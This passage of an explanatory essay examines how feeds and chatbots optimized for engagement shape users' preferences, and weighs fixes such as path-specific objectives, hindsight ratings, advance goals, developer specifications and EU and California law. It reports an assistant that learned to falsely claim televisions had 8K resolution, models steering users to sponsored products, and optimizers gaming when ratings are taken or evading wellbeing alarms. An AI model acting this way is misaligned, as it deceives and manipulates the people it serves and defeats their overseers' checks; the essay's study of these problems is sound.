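$$\text{ordinary: } J(a,\, Z_a) \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } J(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

Z<sub>a</sub> is what Z becomes after action *a*. For a feed, Z could be the viewer's preferences. The feed then gets credit for a clip based only on how she would have responded to it with the preferences she would have had if the feed had followed the default.

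Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, where readers become more interested in whatever they see. They protected readers' interests but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, accuracy hardly changed, and training took less than 15% longer.

But the readers' interests still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed each reader the same topics repeatedly. Removing a system's incentive to influence people therefore does not prevent it from influencing them. The method makes a system safe only if what it protects is *stable*, meaning that side effects rarely cause it much harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences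 from many sources. Learned values seem less stable, because a person learns from each reward regardless of why the system delivered it.

Protecting the wrong variable can also backfire. In the toy model of a viewer and her feed, the optimizer avoids bait only because disappointed viewers come back less. If the designers protected her learned value, V, the optimizer would lose that deterrent and add bait. Protecting only κ works better because the optimizer would gain nothing by raising her craving but would still lose visits by disappointing her. But the company would have to distinguish κ from V, which it can't do from a log of her visits.

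A company also cannot measure the path-specific score with an ordinary experiment, except over a single step. It would need to observe a viewer who saw the new feed but kept the preferences she would have developed under the default, and no such viewer exists. The company has to simulate her, which brings back the simulation's errors.

### Who picks the baseline

Both methods compare the person with what she would have become otherwise. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use as the baseline someone who could see all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed. They settle for random recommendations because a company can simulate those. But nobody lives with a random feed, and it might show a teenager a lot of content that parents would consider unsafe, which makes it a questionable baseline.

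A company could also pick its present product as the default. The product's existing effects on people would then count as natural, and only further changes would be penalized.

An optimizer tied to a person's natural development also has no incentive to help her do better than that, as Carroll and colleagues noted in their 2024 comparison of objectives. If she has an addiction, for example, her natural development may be to become more addicted.

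Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that designers should stop looking for neutrality, since any system that people use repeatedly will shape what they want. They would let a system pursue the person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her urges, goals, identity and values:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t D(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon$$

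D measures how strongly these layers disagree about what to do in situation $s_t$, and ε is the total conflict the system is allowed to cause. This method requires choosing ε instead of a baseline, which is no easier to do on someone else's behalf.

The limit would also be easy to game on its own. A viewer who scrolls at one in the morning and wishes she were asleep has a conflict between an urge and a goal. The system could resolve it by helping her sleep or by persuading her that sleep matters less than she thinks. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want changes in values to be well informed and free of manipulation. Those conditions would rule out the second solution, but they are much harder to measure than the conflict.

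### Asking people later

Another approach keeps the optimizer but gives it a better response signal. The simplest change is to wait before asking for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. The customers gave their ratings either right after the conversation or after learning how the purchase turned out. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

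They then tested the assistants on 200 people. Each person had a requirement for a product, asked about the options by choosing from a few preset questions, and decided whether to buy.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret about the purchase | 64% | 23% |

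The first assistant raised people's expectations, and they rated it before the negative prediction error occurred. Hindsight training removes the reward for raising expectations because a separate simulation supplies the outcome, which the assistant can't change by what it tells the customer. Liang and colleagues show that the method can work even if the simulation is imperfect.

A delayed rating works well for televisions because the screen either has 8K resolution or does not, and the customer's requirement stays the same. Alice's assistant, which soothes her worries about unhealthy food, would also get a good delayed rating, because by then she is content. Kanwal and Tran's test of *reflective endorsement* has the same weakness if used alone, because it judges everything that happened by the preferences the person ends up with. Delaying the rating also helps only with harm that people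 notice, so it could miss false beliefs like those in Sharma's data from Claude.

### Goals set in advance and measures of liking

A feed could instead ask people what they want before they start. If a viewer says at breakfast that she wants to watch for at most half an hour that evening, the system could be scored lower for every minute beyond that. Her urge to watch is probably weaker at breakfast than at midnight, so her answer should be closer to what she endorses.

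An optimizer that controlled the question could ask her in the evening, when she is tempted, or suggest an hour as the default. It could also keep to the half hour but make it more intense, so that she thinks about the app for the rest of the night. Goals set in advance can also be unfair to her, since she may have a good reason to change her mind. One compromise is to let her raise the limit at any time but apply the change only from the next day, when a craving would usually have passed.

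To detect wanting without liking, a company has to measure both. Visits that rise while enjoyment falls would be a warning sign. But a company could easily game a question about enjoyment by choosing when to ask it. In Kirk's trial, an optimizer scored on people's mood right after a conversation would have favoured warmth, while one scored on their wellbeing at the end of the month would have gained little from it. Monthly surveys also tend to miss people who disliked the system so much that they quit.

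Questions about wellbeing are harder to game in a single session, but they give a weak signal because so much else affects a person's wellbeing over a month. They may be more useful as an alarm than as a reward. The company would train on something else and investigate if wellbeing fell. But if it discarded every version that set off the alarm, it would gradually select for versions that didn't, even if they were harmful. Krueger's outer loop produced unwanted behaviour by this kind of selection.

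### What people can do for themselves

In the toy model, switching off notifications helps if it lowers κ, and finding better things to do helps by raising U. A week without the app doesn't by itself change κ or U, so the viewer would go straight back to the app afterwards.

Real breaks seem to do better than that. Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their social media use, and those people were still using it less weeks later. Kanwal and Tran also cite a randomized experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported higher wellbeing. Craving for a drug can grow during the first month without it, which is a reason for caution, though nobody has shown that the same happens with apps.

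Having rewarding alternatives may therefore matter more than abstinence. Jeong's mice lost their memory of an old cue only when sugar also followed a different one. If people learn similarly, an evening with friends would weaken the urge to check a feed more than an evening spent resisting it. The experiment with first-year students, in which only texting another student reduced loneliness, is consistent with this.

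In Kleinberg's model, break reminders would make a feed less moreish by returning the decision to the user's forward-looking system, so sessions would get shorter and the user's welfare would rise. A company judged by session length therefore has a reason to make the reminders easy to dismiss. ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, which gives no figures on how people respond.

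Users can sometimes protect themselves by asking a chatbot to compare the options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve language models that had instructions to favour sponsored products. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option in 45% of trials. That fell to zero when the user's message asked for a comparison, but only to 26% with the most effective rewrite of the operator's instructions. Asking for a comparison protects people who suspect that a chatbot is steering them and don't want it to. It would do little for someone who enjoys the steering, and the test involved no human users.

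AI could also help people who already have a behavioral addiction. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools for gambling, gaming and compulsive internet use. Craving rises and falls through the day, so a weekly appointment can miss the moments when someone needs support. A *just-in-time adaptive intervention* uses data from a phone or wearable device to estimate when someone is at risk, then offers support. In terms of incentive salience, the aim is to intervene when κ is high.

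A good detector of vulnerable moments is dangerous in the wrong product, because an optimizer that times notifications would look for the same moments in much the same data. The audit that George and colleagues propose has this problem too. A tool scored on how often people return would also have the incentive it was meant to counteract, although a tool can't help people who abandon it. Eken and colleagues count better engagement among the benefits of adaptive tools and list engagement and validation among the field's unsolved problems.

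### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version organized around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and a new subsection explains how past conversations and memories should inform how the model interprets a user's intent.

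Respecting a user's intent can conflict with supporting her agency when earlier conversations have helped to form that intent. A user who has come to rely on a chatbot for every decision may sincerely want it to make the next one, even though helping her to decide would better support her agency. Dependence of this kind is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases.

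OpenAI is adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company also trained ChatGPT to recognize when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with other people. If the advice works, it raises U, which few engagement-based systems have an incentive to do.

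In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. We return to such a friend because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled. Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

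This standard is close to endorsed value and has the same difficulty, since a chatbot may have helped to shape the person's reflection. Other parts of training can also weaken the effect of written principles. Williams and colleagues, for example, found that standard safety examples barely reduced their chatbot's harmful behaviour. The response signal a developer chooses, and the test results it uses to decide which version to release, may therefore matter as much as its published principles.

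### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers unintended distortion as well as intended distortion, so a company can't escape it just by saying that the optimizer found the technique on its own. But a regulator would have to show that the technique seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and click logs are poor evidence of that.

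Regulators can also use the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their design. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Act with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

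California passed a law in 2024 that requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a child an "addictive feed". A federal appeals court let most of the law stand in September 2025 but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. The definition of an addictive feed depends mainly on whether the feed uses information about the user to select posts, not on what it optimizes for. It would cover a personalized feed that optimized for children's wellbeing, but not a feed that showed every child the same stream of cliffhangers.

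A second California law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. An early draft would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, the feature that makes uncertain cues so attractive to rats, but legislators removed this requirement. The final version requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The rule applies to continuing conversations, but the young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots stood out for how often they used them rather than for how long. A teenager who opens a companion app twenty times a day for ten minutes each time uses it for more than three hours but might never see the reminder.
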